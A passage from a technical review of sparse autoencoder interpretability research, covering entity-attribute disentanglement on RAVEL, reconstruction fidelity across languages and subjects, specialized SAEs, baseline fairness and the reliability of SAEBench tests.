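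Matching the neurons is an even weaker result than it seems. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, which gave the correct country 96% of the time but the correct continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, it copied only 12% of them, which left the country unchanged but again gave the correct continent only about half the time. In effect, the mask copied nearly everything or nearly nothing. Such an edit gets the continent right whenever both cities are on the same continent. If that were true of 45% of the pairs, copying everything or nothing would score about 72% without separating the attributes. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies followed the same pattern.

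### Splicing alone removed knowledge

Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the activation on the city's name with its reconstruction, without changing any latents. GPT-2 had answered all these prompts correctly before the replacement. The table gives the percentage it still answered correctly in the country test and in the continent test, and the squared error on the country prompts.

| SAE | Layer 1, still correct | Layer 1, squared error | Layer 5, still correct | Layer 5, squared error |
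|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 / 95 | 152 | 88 / 90 | 644 |
| Bloom | 56 / 47 | 551 | 77 / 86 | 937 |
| Apollo, predictions only | 67 / 35 | 2,245 | 83 / 61 | 2,353 |
| Apollo, predictions and later layers | 1 / 0 | 2,130 | 84 / 76 | 2,383 |

Every SAE removed some knowledge, from 5% of the answers to nearly all of them. This is direct evidence that reconstructions can lose facts about entities, and it doesn't depend on choosing the right latents.

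Squared error was a poor predictor of how much knowledge was lost. At layer 5, the second Apollo SAE had almost four times the error of the OpenAI SAE but preserved nearly as many correct answers on the country prompts. Chaudhary and Geiger regard this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps preserve the model's knowledge.

The near-total loss at layer 1 is hard to reconcile with the intervention scores. With the same SAE and layer, edits to the country produced the correct new one 86% of the time. Those edits also pass through the decoder, so they should have failed if its output carried almost no usable information about the city. The losses for the other SAEs are more credible.

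The experiment is small and uses easy cases. Cities whose names are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are usually well known, and the model already answered correctly about them before splicing. The results therefore show that splicing can damage knowledge of familiar places, but not how it affects knowledge of obscure ones.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on the same task

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, repeated the city test on larger models with the released suites. It again used learned masks for neurons and latents, with DAS as the supervised reference. Half of its prompts require a new answer and half require the old one, so leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

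| Units copied | Gemma 2: continent | Gemma 2: country | Gemma 2: language | Llama 3.1: continent | Llama 3.1: country | Llama 3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

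The SAE latents beat the neurons by one point in two columns and lost in the other four. Averaged over layers, the neurons scored higher in all six. For the country attribute in Gemma 2, the latents did no better than copying the whole activation. The 2024 conclusion about GPT-2 small also held for these much larger language models.

DAS also scored much lower here than in GPT-2, so part of the difficulty may come from how larger models store these facts or from the harder set of prompts and cities, either of which would limit any SAE.

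### What the leftover error does to the test

SAEBench includes its own version of RAVEL, which most papers on new SAE designs now use. Karvonen and colleagues test cities and Nobel laureates, train one mask for both cause and isolation, and report a supervised skyline of 0.87. They choose the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. They keep only six attributes: a city's country, continent and language, and a laureate's country of birth, field and gender. This leaves out latitude, longitude, birth year and award year, the attributes that come closest to identifying one entity.

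In several other SAEBench tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the original reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so that only the change affects the model. Doing this in RAVEL made the edits less successful and often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, probably because the error on "Paris" still contains information about Paris, which moves the model's answer back toward France. If so, the SAE misses some entity-specific information, although the small drop in score suggests that this information had limited influence on these shared attributes.

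The disentangle score is precise enough for comparisons between SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and found that a difference as small as 0.004 between two single runs is meaningful. For the cause score alone, the threshold is 0.075. Since the disentangle score is the average of cause and isolation, it can only be this stable if the two move in opposite directions from run to run. Apparently, masks that change the target more also protect everything else less.

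### More latents or more active latents?

If SAEs fail on entities because they have too few latents, wider ones should do better. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, tested 40 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives disentangle scores for some of them, with L0 in parentheses.

| Width | L0 near 20 | L0 near 70 | L0 near 200 |
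|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.599 (22) | 0.696 (82) | 0.721 (176) |
| 262K | 0.636 (21) | 0.704 (67) | 0.752 (243) |
| 524K | 0.614 (22) | 0.696 (65) | 0.756 (227) |
| 1M | 0.591 (19) | 0.693 (73) | 0.742 (207) |

Raising L0 from about 20 to about 200 improved the score by 0.12 to 0.15 at every width. Widening the SAE from 16K to a million latents made almost no difference when L0 was near 20 or 70. When L0 was near 200, the wider SAEs scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, but some of them also had a higher L0. With an L0 of 445, the 16K SAE reached 0.749, close to the best score of any width.

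Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs tend to score best on RAVEL at a high L0, often above 400. They suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to pack several concepts into each latent, which makes it harder to change one attribute alone. For editing facts, a denser SAE is therefore a better first choice than a wider one.

These results don't rule out that greater width helps SAEs capture entity-specific information. A million-latent SAE might have a latent for Lyon that a 16K one lacks, but that latent would hardly raise its RAVEL score, because RAVEL tests only attributes that many entities share.

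### A new method comes closer to the skyline

Most changes to SAE design have had little effect on RAVEL scores. *C²R* adds a training constraint that reduces absorption, but its scores are about the same as those of ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text, reports an isolation score of 0.65, better than its baselines. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of seven designs, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual values of L0, but often not when L0 was above 200.

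Vafaii and colleagues report a larger gain with a design called BeFOND, which differs from an ordinary SAE in two ways that could matter for entities:

- **Inference:** BeFOND has no encoder. It updates its estimate of which latents are present over several steps, and latents with overlapping directions compete. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others.
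- **Learning:** In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction shrinks in proportion to how often its feature occurs. BeFOND's learning rule divides out this factor, which removes the difference entirely under simplifying assumptions.

On artificial data with as many latents as true features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any other design tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it had the highest disentangle score at every width:

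| Design | Training tokens | 16K | 65K | 131K | 524K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, best L0 | 4–8 billion | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.756 |

If the skyline of 0.87 also applies to this setup, BeFOND closes about 60% of the gap between it and the best Gemma Scope SAE. The comparison with Gemma Scope is confounded by several differences, including that BeFOND was trained on whitened activations and Gemma Scope on ordinary ones. The comparison with BatchTopK is cleaner, because those SAEs used the same whitened activations and the same number of tokens as BeFOND, and Vafaii and colleagues chose the L0 that suited those SAEs best. However, BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

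BeFOND's score is the clearest reported gain over a released suite on entity attributes. But the test uses familiar entities, so it doesn't show that BeFOND captures more about rare ones. The gain could equally come from the competition between latents, or from BeFOND's treatment of each latent as either present or absent.

Later work has therefore only partly changed the 2024 verdict. A better dictionary can separate facts about entities more cleanly than the released SAEs do. But plain neurons still do better than those SAEs in the best available comparison, and Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND only with other dictionaries, not with neurons. A high RAVEL score is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a nearly fixed random decoder scored as well as a fully trained one.

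### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Released SAEs clearly preserve one kind of information about entities, namely whether the model recognizes their names. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent in Gemma Scope that is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar latents for Llama 3.1 8B in Llama Scope.

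To find them, they asked the models about players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. This can mislabel some entities, since a model can guess correctly or fail on the particular attributes asked about. They then scored each latent by

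separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

and used the reverse difference for unknown-entity latents. To find general latents, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four entity types. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. As a further check, they used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were more active on these titles and the known-entity latents less active.

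The latents also affect the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the activations, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding this direction could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

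These additions were about twice as long as a typical activation, so by themselves they don't show how the model normally behaves. In a more convincing experiment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The SAEs came from the base model, so chat training appears to have used a signal that already existed.

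The mechanism involves the attention heads that retrieve facts, which normally attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

### Familiarity is much less than the facts

A latent for known entities indicates the same thing for LeBron James, San Francisco and the Beatles, which is that the model recognizes the name. Later layers can use it as a signal to look up facts, but it doesn't contain facts such as James's birth date, the state San Francisco is in or the names of the Beatles' members. Familiarity is also much easier for an SAE to learn than any particular fact, because it applies to a large share of all names and each fact applies to few.

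Ferrando and colleagues' experiments also don't measure reconstruction. They added a multiple of one decoder direction to the original activation and left the rest unchanged, including whatever the SAE had failed to capture. The model could therefore still use facts that would have disappeared if they had replaced the activation with its reconstruction.

If an SAE kept the familiarity signal but lost the facts, splicing it in could make a model answer confidently but wrongly about people it normally describes accurately. This prediction follows from the mechanism Ferrando and colleagues describe, but their experiments don't test it. A test would measure refusals and wrong answers separately, with and without the SAE.

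### Do obscure entities lose more?

The claim that SAEs lose knowledge about particular entities combines several claims with different support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Splicing can remove facts about entities | Measured, for 40 familiar cities in GPT-2 small |
| Released SAEs separate an entity's attributes less well than supervised directions | Measured, in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
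| The loss is greater for obscure entities | Inferred from the way training favors frequent features |
| Wider SAEs keep more facts about obscure entities | Inferred from the larger number of latents |

The inferences are plausible, but neither Chaudhary and Geiger's splicing test nor the RAVEL results above can confirm them, because these tests favor entities the model already handles well and do not group results by how well known an entity is. Gurnee also found almost no correlation between a token's frequency and its excess damage in GPT-2, which is another reason for caution.

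Even a test that grouped entities by popularity could mislead. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that current models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and far fewer of the rare ones.

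Rare facts may therefore be easier to lose, even if the SAE reconstructs them equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores the correct answer above its closest rival by 3 for a popular fact and 0.5 for a rare one. If splicing in the SAE lowers both margins by 1, the model still answers the popular question correctly but gets the rare one wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the SAE would seem to have lost only the rare fact, although both margins fell equally.

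A fair test would use only facts the original model gets right, and would measure the fall in the margin as well as the number of wrong answers. To show how fragile each fact is, it would also need a control that changes the activations by the same amount in realistic directions, like the ones Lee and Heimersheim used. Gemma Scope already has suitable SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16K to a million latents, with several L0 values at each width.

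## Which other subjects and languages are reconstructed worst?

Most fidelity scores are averages over general text, nearly all of it in English. The few published breakdowns show the largest losses in other languages, followed by technical subjects such as chemistry.

### Parliamentary speeches and math problems

DeepMind's researchers measured delta loss separately on several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Splicing in the SAEs raised the loss least on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated problems, and most on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. *Gemma Scope* plots these results without giving exact values. It suggests that the math problems are easy because they are formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs' training text was mostly English.

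Delta loss alone cannot confirm either explanation. If a model is almost certain of the next token, a moderate error in the activation may not change its prediction, so a low delta loss on math problems does not show that the SAE reconstructed the activations well. Europarl differs from web text in both language and style.

### One SAE, eight languages

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured explained variance on several subjects and languages. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents on layer 24 activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, using English educational web pages, and also tested a Llama Scope SAE from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each subject or language, they then trained a small second SAE to reconstruct the original SAE's error and added the two outputs. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a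 time.

| Text | Qwen SAE | With second SAE | Llama Scope | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 | – | – |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 | – | – |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 | – | – |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 | – | – |
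| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | – | – |

The Qwen SAE did worst on the two languages not written in the Latin alphabet. It did almost as well on UN debates as on web pages, which suggests that Europarl is hard because of its languages rather than its political style.

The SAE explained about as much variance on chemistry as on Dutch. But with the SAE in place, the language model's loss was only 0.94 on chemistry, compared with 2.39 on general text, because the chemistry text is easy to predict. Loss can therefore be low even when the reconstruction is poor, and this may also be the case for the math problems in the Pile.

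The second SAE reduced the loss on Russian from 4.72 to 2.06, making the typical probability of the correct token about 14 times higher. Neither the language model nor the original SAE had changed, so much of the damage came from the original SAE lacking directions that a few more latents could supply. This supports DeepMind's explanation for Europarl. Part of the correction may come from a single latent that is active throughout Russian text and makes up for the difference between the average Russian and English activations.

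Llama Scope explained nearly as much variance on Russian as on English, so SAEs don't always reconstruct Russian poorly. The training text may explain the difference, since Llama Scope's SlimPajama is a broader mix than the web pages used for the Qwen SAE, but the two language models also differ. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trains two sets of SAEs for each language model, with identical designs and settings. One set is trained on 2.1 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and the other on the same number of tokens spread evenly over 21 languages. The paper's aim was to study how well SAEs can control a model's output language, but measuring delta loss by language on these pairs would isolate the effect of the training text on fidelity.

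### A language signal that few latents carry

Some newer figures for multilingual prompts look like a ranking of the released suites. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, calculated

fidelity = 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

at the last token of translation prompts. Depending on the layer, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 with Llama Scope, from 0.45 to 0.73 with Qwen-Scope, and from 0.90 to 0.96 with Gemma Scope 2. These numbers are not explained variance. The formula does not square the lengths, so a fidelity of 0.55 means a squared error of 0.45², or about 20% of the activation's squared length. All the measurements also come from a single position, the colon after the name of the target language, and the three language models differ. Without the same measurement on English-only prompts, the figures do not show whether the SAEs do worse on multilingual text.

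Qian and Scherrer wanted to test whether a few latents control the language of a model's output, but they could not do so on Llama because the sparse autoencoders' reconstructions were too poor.

In Gemma 3 4B, where fidelity was high, Qian and Scherrer copied the activation at the last token from a prompt asking for English into one asking for another language. At around layers 15 and 16, this made 76–97% of the outputs English. Adding and removing the latents associated with the two languages left the share of English outputs at 0–5%. The 50 most relevant latents could represent 80% of the difference between the two sets of activations at layer 13, but only about half of it at the layers where copying began to work. An SAE can therefore reconstruct an activation closely without representing an important language signal in a few latents. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that a different dictionary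 or choice of latents might have captured this signal.

### Training on medical text alone

If general training covers a subject poorly, one solution is to train an autoencoder on that subject alone. *Resurrecting the Salmon* does this for medicine, using about 195,000 question-and-answer examples (roughly 50 million tokens). About 94% come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the rest come from licensing exams, the medical parts of MMLU and questions about research abstracts. Every example gives the question, then any answer options, the correct answer and any explanation.

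The SAEs use JumpReLU and reconstruct the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their widths match the Gemma Scope SAEs, from 16K up to a million latents for the 9B model. Each was trained on 49 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

On medical text, the new SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every L0, and loss recovered was also higher. The paper does not specify whether the 15–20% is relative or in percentage points. With a Gemma Scope baseline of 70%, for example, the new SAEs would explain 81–84% of the variance if the gain is relative and 85–90% if it is in percentage points.

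The medical latents also had more specific descriptions, such as taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope examples include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Both sets of examples scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability, so they differ in what the latents describe rather than in how well the descriptions fit.

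A linear map could predict a smaller share of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, but the remaining nonlinear error was larger as a share of the activation's variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma Scope leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear error, and the medical SAE leaves 20% unexplained, a tenth of it linear. The linear error falls from 15% to 2% of the variance, but the nonlinear error rises from 15% to 18%. If linear error comes mostly from features the SAE hasn't learned, as Engels and colleagues proposed, medical training added missing features but did not make the SAE represent its features more accurately.

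### Freed capacity or familiar test text?

*Resurrecting the Salmon* attributes the gain to freed capacity, since an SAE trained only on medicine does not need latents for law or computer code. But the medical SAEs also had an advantage because they were tested on familiar text. An SAE adjusts its directions, thresholds and constant vector to its training text, including the layout of exam questions. Training used almost the whole collection, and the paper describes no held-out test set. Memorization of individual activations is probably a minor problem, since 49 million tokens is about one pass through the data, but familiarity with the format could matter a great deal.

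The paper describes a consistent advantage for the medical SAEs in a comparison that includes very wide SAEs. If a shortage of latents were the main cause, that advantage should shrink as both kinds of SAE become wider. The consistency counts against freed capacity as the only explanation, but the target L0 rose along with width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

An earlier experiment, in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), separated subject from format more carefully. The researchers took a general SAE for Gemma 2B that had been trained on OpenWebText, a general web collection. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find related passages in that collection, then fine-tuned the SAE on 13.9 million tokens of those passages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original SAE on OpenWebText as a whole. They tested both fine-tuned SAEs on physics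 papers and on physics questions written as instructions.

They compared three ways of choosing the passages:

- **Word matching** ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words.
- **Dense retrieval** converts passages into vectors with a separate neural network and picks those whose vectors are closest to the seed's.
- **Gradient matching** takes passages found by either of these methods and picks those whose effect on the SAE's weights is most like the seed's.

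All three methods gave a lower language-model loss on physics papers than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Gradient matching was best, with dense retrieval close behind. The fine-tuning passages came from the web and the test text did not, so the gain cannot come simply from training and testing on the same documents. Word matching did much worse on the physics questions than on the papers. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the seed itself, results improved on the papers and worsened on the questions. This is direct evidence that an SAE can adapt to a format instead of a subject.

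Koriagin and colleagues compared adding a second SAE with fine-tuning the whole original SAE on the new text. Their results help show how much of a specialized SAE's gain requires reconstructing other subjects less well. The table gives explained variance for the Qwen SAE.

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
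| Second SAE added | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.448–0.517 |

Adding a second SAE achieved between half and three quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning, with almost no loss on general text. This part of the gain cannot come from taking latents away from other subjects, because the original latents do not change. It also needs little extra capacity, since the second SAE's 1,024 latents are only 3% of the width of the Llama Scope SAE. The rest of the gain comes from altering existing latents, which also makes the SAE much worse on general text. After full fine-tuning, the SAE used 66 to 95 latents on general text, up from 50, but explained much less of the variance.

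The second SAE needs enough training to stay inactive on unrelated text. Koriagin and colleagues found that training it on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. With a billion tokens, they could add the second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates together and lose less than one percentage point on general text.

The medical gain therefore probably comes from both causes. Measuring how much each contributes would require training a general SAE with the same code on 49 million tokens, then testing both SAEs on general text, held-out exam questions and medical writing in another format, such as clinical notes.

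### Giving the worst-reconstructed text more weight

Choosing different text is one way to help rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also changed how much each example counts in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a few badly reconstructed examples have little influence. *Tilted* training minimizes

(1/t) ln[ (exp(tL₁) + exp(tL₂) + … + exp(tLₙ)) / N ]

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses of the N examples in a batch and t is the tilt. Near t = 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For example, take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. Their average is 2, and each gets half the weight. With t = 1, the tilted loss is 2.43 and the second example gets 88% of the weight. With t = 10, the tilted loss is 2.93 and almost all the weight is on the second example.

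In a small test on a model trained on children's stories, tilted training reduced the largest errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, a higher tilt increased the share of rare tokens that at least one latent promotes as a next token. The latents were broader, but descriptions of them predicted their activity better. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for coverage, which is more useful for detecting a rare concept than for controlling it.

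Massive activations can also produce very large squared errors, so a high loss does not always mean that a concept is rare. These errors could lead tilted training to put most of its weight on a few extreme tokens unless the developer filters or rescales them.

The same team tested whether specialized SAEs help edit a classifier. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then deleted latents that carried gender information and measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often.

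| SAEs used for editing | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, starting from the cut SAEs | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the specialized SAEs' advantage. When the SAEs were cut to an eighth of that width, the advantage was large and remained after retraining, as one would expect if specialization matters most when latents are scarce. The cut SAEs are an extreme case, though, because the researchers discarded latents from full-width SAEs instead of training narrow ones.

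Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should test changes to the training data, the objective and the encoder separately. A specialized SAE with tilted training changes both the data and the objective, so its overall score does not show which change helped.

### What can still be read out

Even on well-covered text, minimizing squared error favors the directions in which activations vary most. Information about the subject or language may lie in a direction with little variance, as the identity of a city can, and may therefore be lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) measures this loss directly.

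A linear readout predicts a property, such as whether a text is in Russian, from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Put the activations of n tokens into the rows of a matrix X, and the values of the property into a list y. Ridge regression, which fits the weights while penalizing large ones, gives the predictions

K(X)y, where K(X) = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The next step is to fit a new readout to the reconstructions X̂ and compare the predictions:

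distortion = ‖K(X)y − K(X̂)y‖²

If the distortion is small, the property is about as easy to read from the reconstructions as from the original activations. Adding up the squared entries of K(X) − K(X̂) covers all possible properties equally.

Suppose the activations vary along several perpendicular directions, and the squared values along one of them add up to s. Leaving out that direction adds s to the squared error, but it adds only

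(s / (s + nλ))²

to the total distortion. With nλ = 1, two directions with s = 100 and s = 4 cost 100 and 4 in squared error, a ratio of 25. In distortion they cost 0.98 and 0.64, a ratio of about 1.5. Once a property is easy to read out, making its direction even stronger hardly increases its importance.

Leaving out the first direction still adds more error by either measure. Deshpande proves that if the only limit is the number of directions kept, the same directions are best to keep under both measures. A user can change which direction matters more by giving some properties more weight. If the properties that depend on the second direction count double, leaving it out adds an error of 1.28, which is more than leaving out the first.

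The new SAE minimizes a weighted sum of relative squared error and relative distortion, subject to its usual sparsity constraint. The squared error term is needed because rotating all the activations would leave every refitted readout intact but give later layers of the language model an input they cannot use.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with the distortion term in one SAE of each pair and not the other. The term reduced distortion by 10.6–11.4%, while squared error stayed the same or fell very slightly. Giving the term more weight reduced distortion by 24% but raised squared error by 7%. The term made each training step about 21% slower.

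The improvement was uneven. For random choices of y, the new SAE was clearly better 67–69% of the time and clearly worse 9–10% of the time. It lowered the KL divergence of the model's predictions by 1–3% on web text, but accuracy fell by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, classifiers using five latents became slightly worse at detecting known concepts. So a property can remain readable from the whole reconstruction even when no small group of latents represents it.

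The GPT-2 experiments did not test readouts for languages or subjects, and they fitted and compared each readout on the same group of 128 tokens. The evidence that weighting helps comes from artificial data, where it reduced the distortion of chosen properties by 25%. It is therefore unknown whether the method would help with Russian or chemistry, but Deshpande shows that two SAEs with equal squared error and sparsity can preserve different information.

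### What an average hides

Suppose a test set is 95% general English and 5% Russian, and the Qwen SAE explains 0.719 of the variance in the English text and 0.455 in the Russian. If both kinds of text have the same variance and the same average activation, the combined score is 0.706. That is only about one percentage point below the English score, so a reader could easily miss how poorly the SAE reconstructs Russian.

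FVU can be lower, and so better, on the combined text than on any of its parts. Suppose half the text is in each of two languages, and within each language the variance is 80 and the squared error is 20, so FVU is 25%. If the languages have different average activations, combining them adds variance, say 20. The squared error is still 20 but the total variance is now 100, so FVU falls to 20%, and part of the variance the SAE appears to explain is just the difference between the two languages.

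For each language or subject, a useful breakdown would therefore report:

- **Squared error and FVU**, with the variance measured around that group's own average activation.
- **The original model's loss and delta loss**, because a small increase on very predictable text can hide a large reconstruction error. Between languages, loss per character is fairer than loss per token, because a tokenizer may split one language into many more tokens than another.
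- **L0**, which ranged from 47 to 58 across the texts in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments even though the SAE was the same.
- **The group's share of the SAE's training text**, and results on a second source in a different format.
- **The worst-reconstructed tokens**, since an average within one language can hide failures on particular topics just as a general average hides failures on particular languages.

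## How do released suites serve as baselines, and are the comparisons fair?

Researchers who design a new kind of SAE usually train a few on a modest amount of text and compare them with downloaded ones. In two papers from October 2026, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow trained the SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* on 28.7 million tokens, and Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND, the design without an encoder, on 50 million. Both papers use Gemma Scope SAEs as baselines, which DeepMind trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens. The SAEs also differ in many ways besides the amount of training, so a new SAE's higher score after so little training may be less impressive than it looks.

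### What has to match

To compare two designs fairly, researchers need to use the same language model, layer and site, the same width and L0, and the same amount and kind of training text, and to rescale and filter the activations in the same way. The table gives one example of each mismatch. A mismatch can favor either the new SAE or the released one. Vafaii and colleagues measured the probing scores on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

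| What differs | Example | Which SAE gains |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B or GPT-2 small | The one for Gemma, where probing is more accurate |
| Layer | 12 or 20 in Gemma 2 2B | The one at layer 12, in Noroozi and colleagues' measurements of explained variance |
| Site | Residual stream or MLP output | The one for the MLP output, on delta loss |
| Width | 16K or a million latents, with L0 near 80 | The wider one on reconstruction, the narrower one on probing with one latent (0.763 and 0.753) |
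| L0 | 41 or 82, both 16K | The denser one on reconstruction and probing (0.763 and 0.752), the sparser one if the aim is a short explanation |
| Training tokens | 50 million or 8 billion | Usually the one with more, but some tests give lower scores after longer training |
| Training text | English web pages or a multilingual mix | The one whose training text is closer to the test text |
| Normalization | Ordinary or whitened activations | The one trained on the kind of activation used to calculate FVU |
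| Token filtering | Training with or without massive activations | The one trained with them if the test includes them, possibly the other if it doesn't |

Training an ordinary SAE alongside the new one, on the same activations and with the same code, removes most of these mismatches. Any remaining difference in score then comes from the design or from chance. A released SAE is useful as a second baseline because it shows whether the new SAE improves on what people can already download. Differences in training budget don't invalidate that comparison, but they make it hard to tell why one SAE is better.

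Researchers need to take particular care with L0 because JumpReLU SAEs don't have a fixed number of active latents. They have to pair each new SAE with the released one whose L0 is closest. Doubling L0 from 41 to 82 raised the probing score in the table by 0.011, which is as much as many new designs improve it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, with directly comparable baselines. A real improvement should then appear across the range, not just at one point where the pairing happened to be favorable.

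### Eight tests in SAEBench

SAEBench has become the standard way to make these comparisons. Four of its eight tests have already come up: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL. The other four look for more specific abilities:

- The absorption test looks for the gaps described earlier, in latents that detect a word's first letter.
- The unlearning test sets latents associated with biology to negative values. A good SAE makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it still answers other questions correctly.
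- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much deleting a few latents improves a classifier that has learned a misleading association, like the earlier one between gender and profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most relevant to one class. The classifier for that class should get worse, and the classifiers for other classes should not.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from 4K to 65K and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than the others, but for L0 between 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their advantage at separating concepts grew with width. A developer who compared the designs only on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity would have rejected Matryoshka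 SAEs.

### How reliable are the tests?

This result depends on the tests measuring what they are supposed to. David Chanin checked six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, beginning with how much the scores vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on one 65K Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the standard deviation of the five scores is s, two single scores have to differ by

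2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores vary, and 2.78 is the multiplier that five runs require.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
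| Probing, original version, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset version of probing, added to SAEBench after its publication, is the most reliable test in the audit. When probing uses one latent, this version can detect differences about nine times smaller than the original can.

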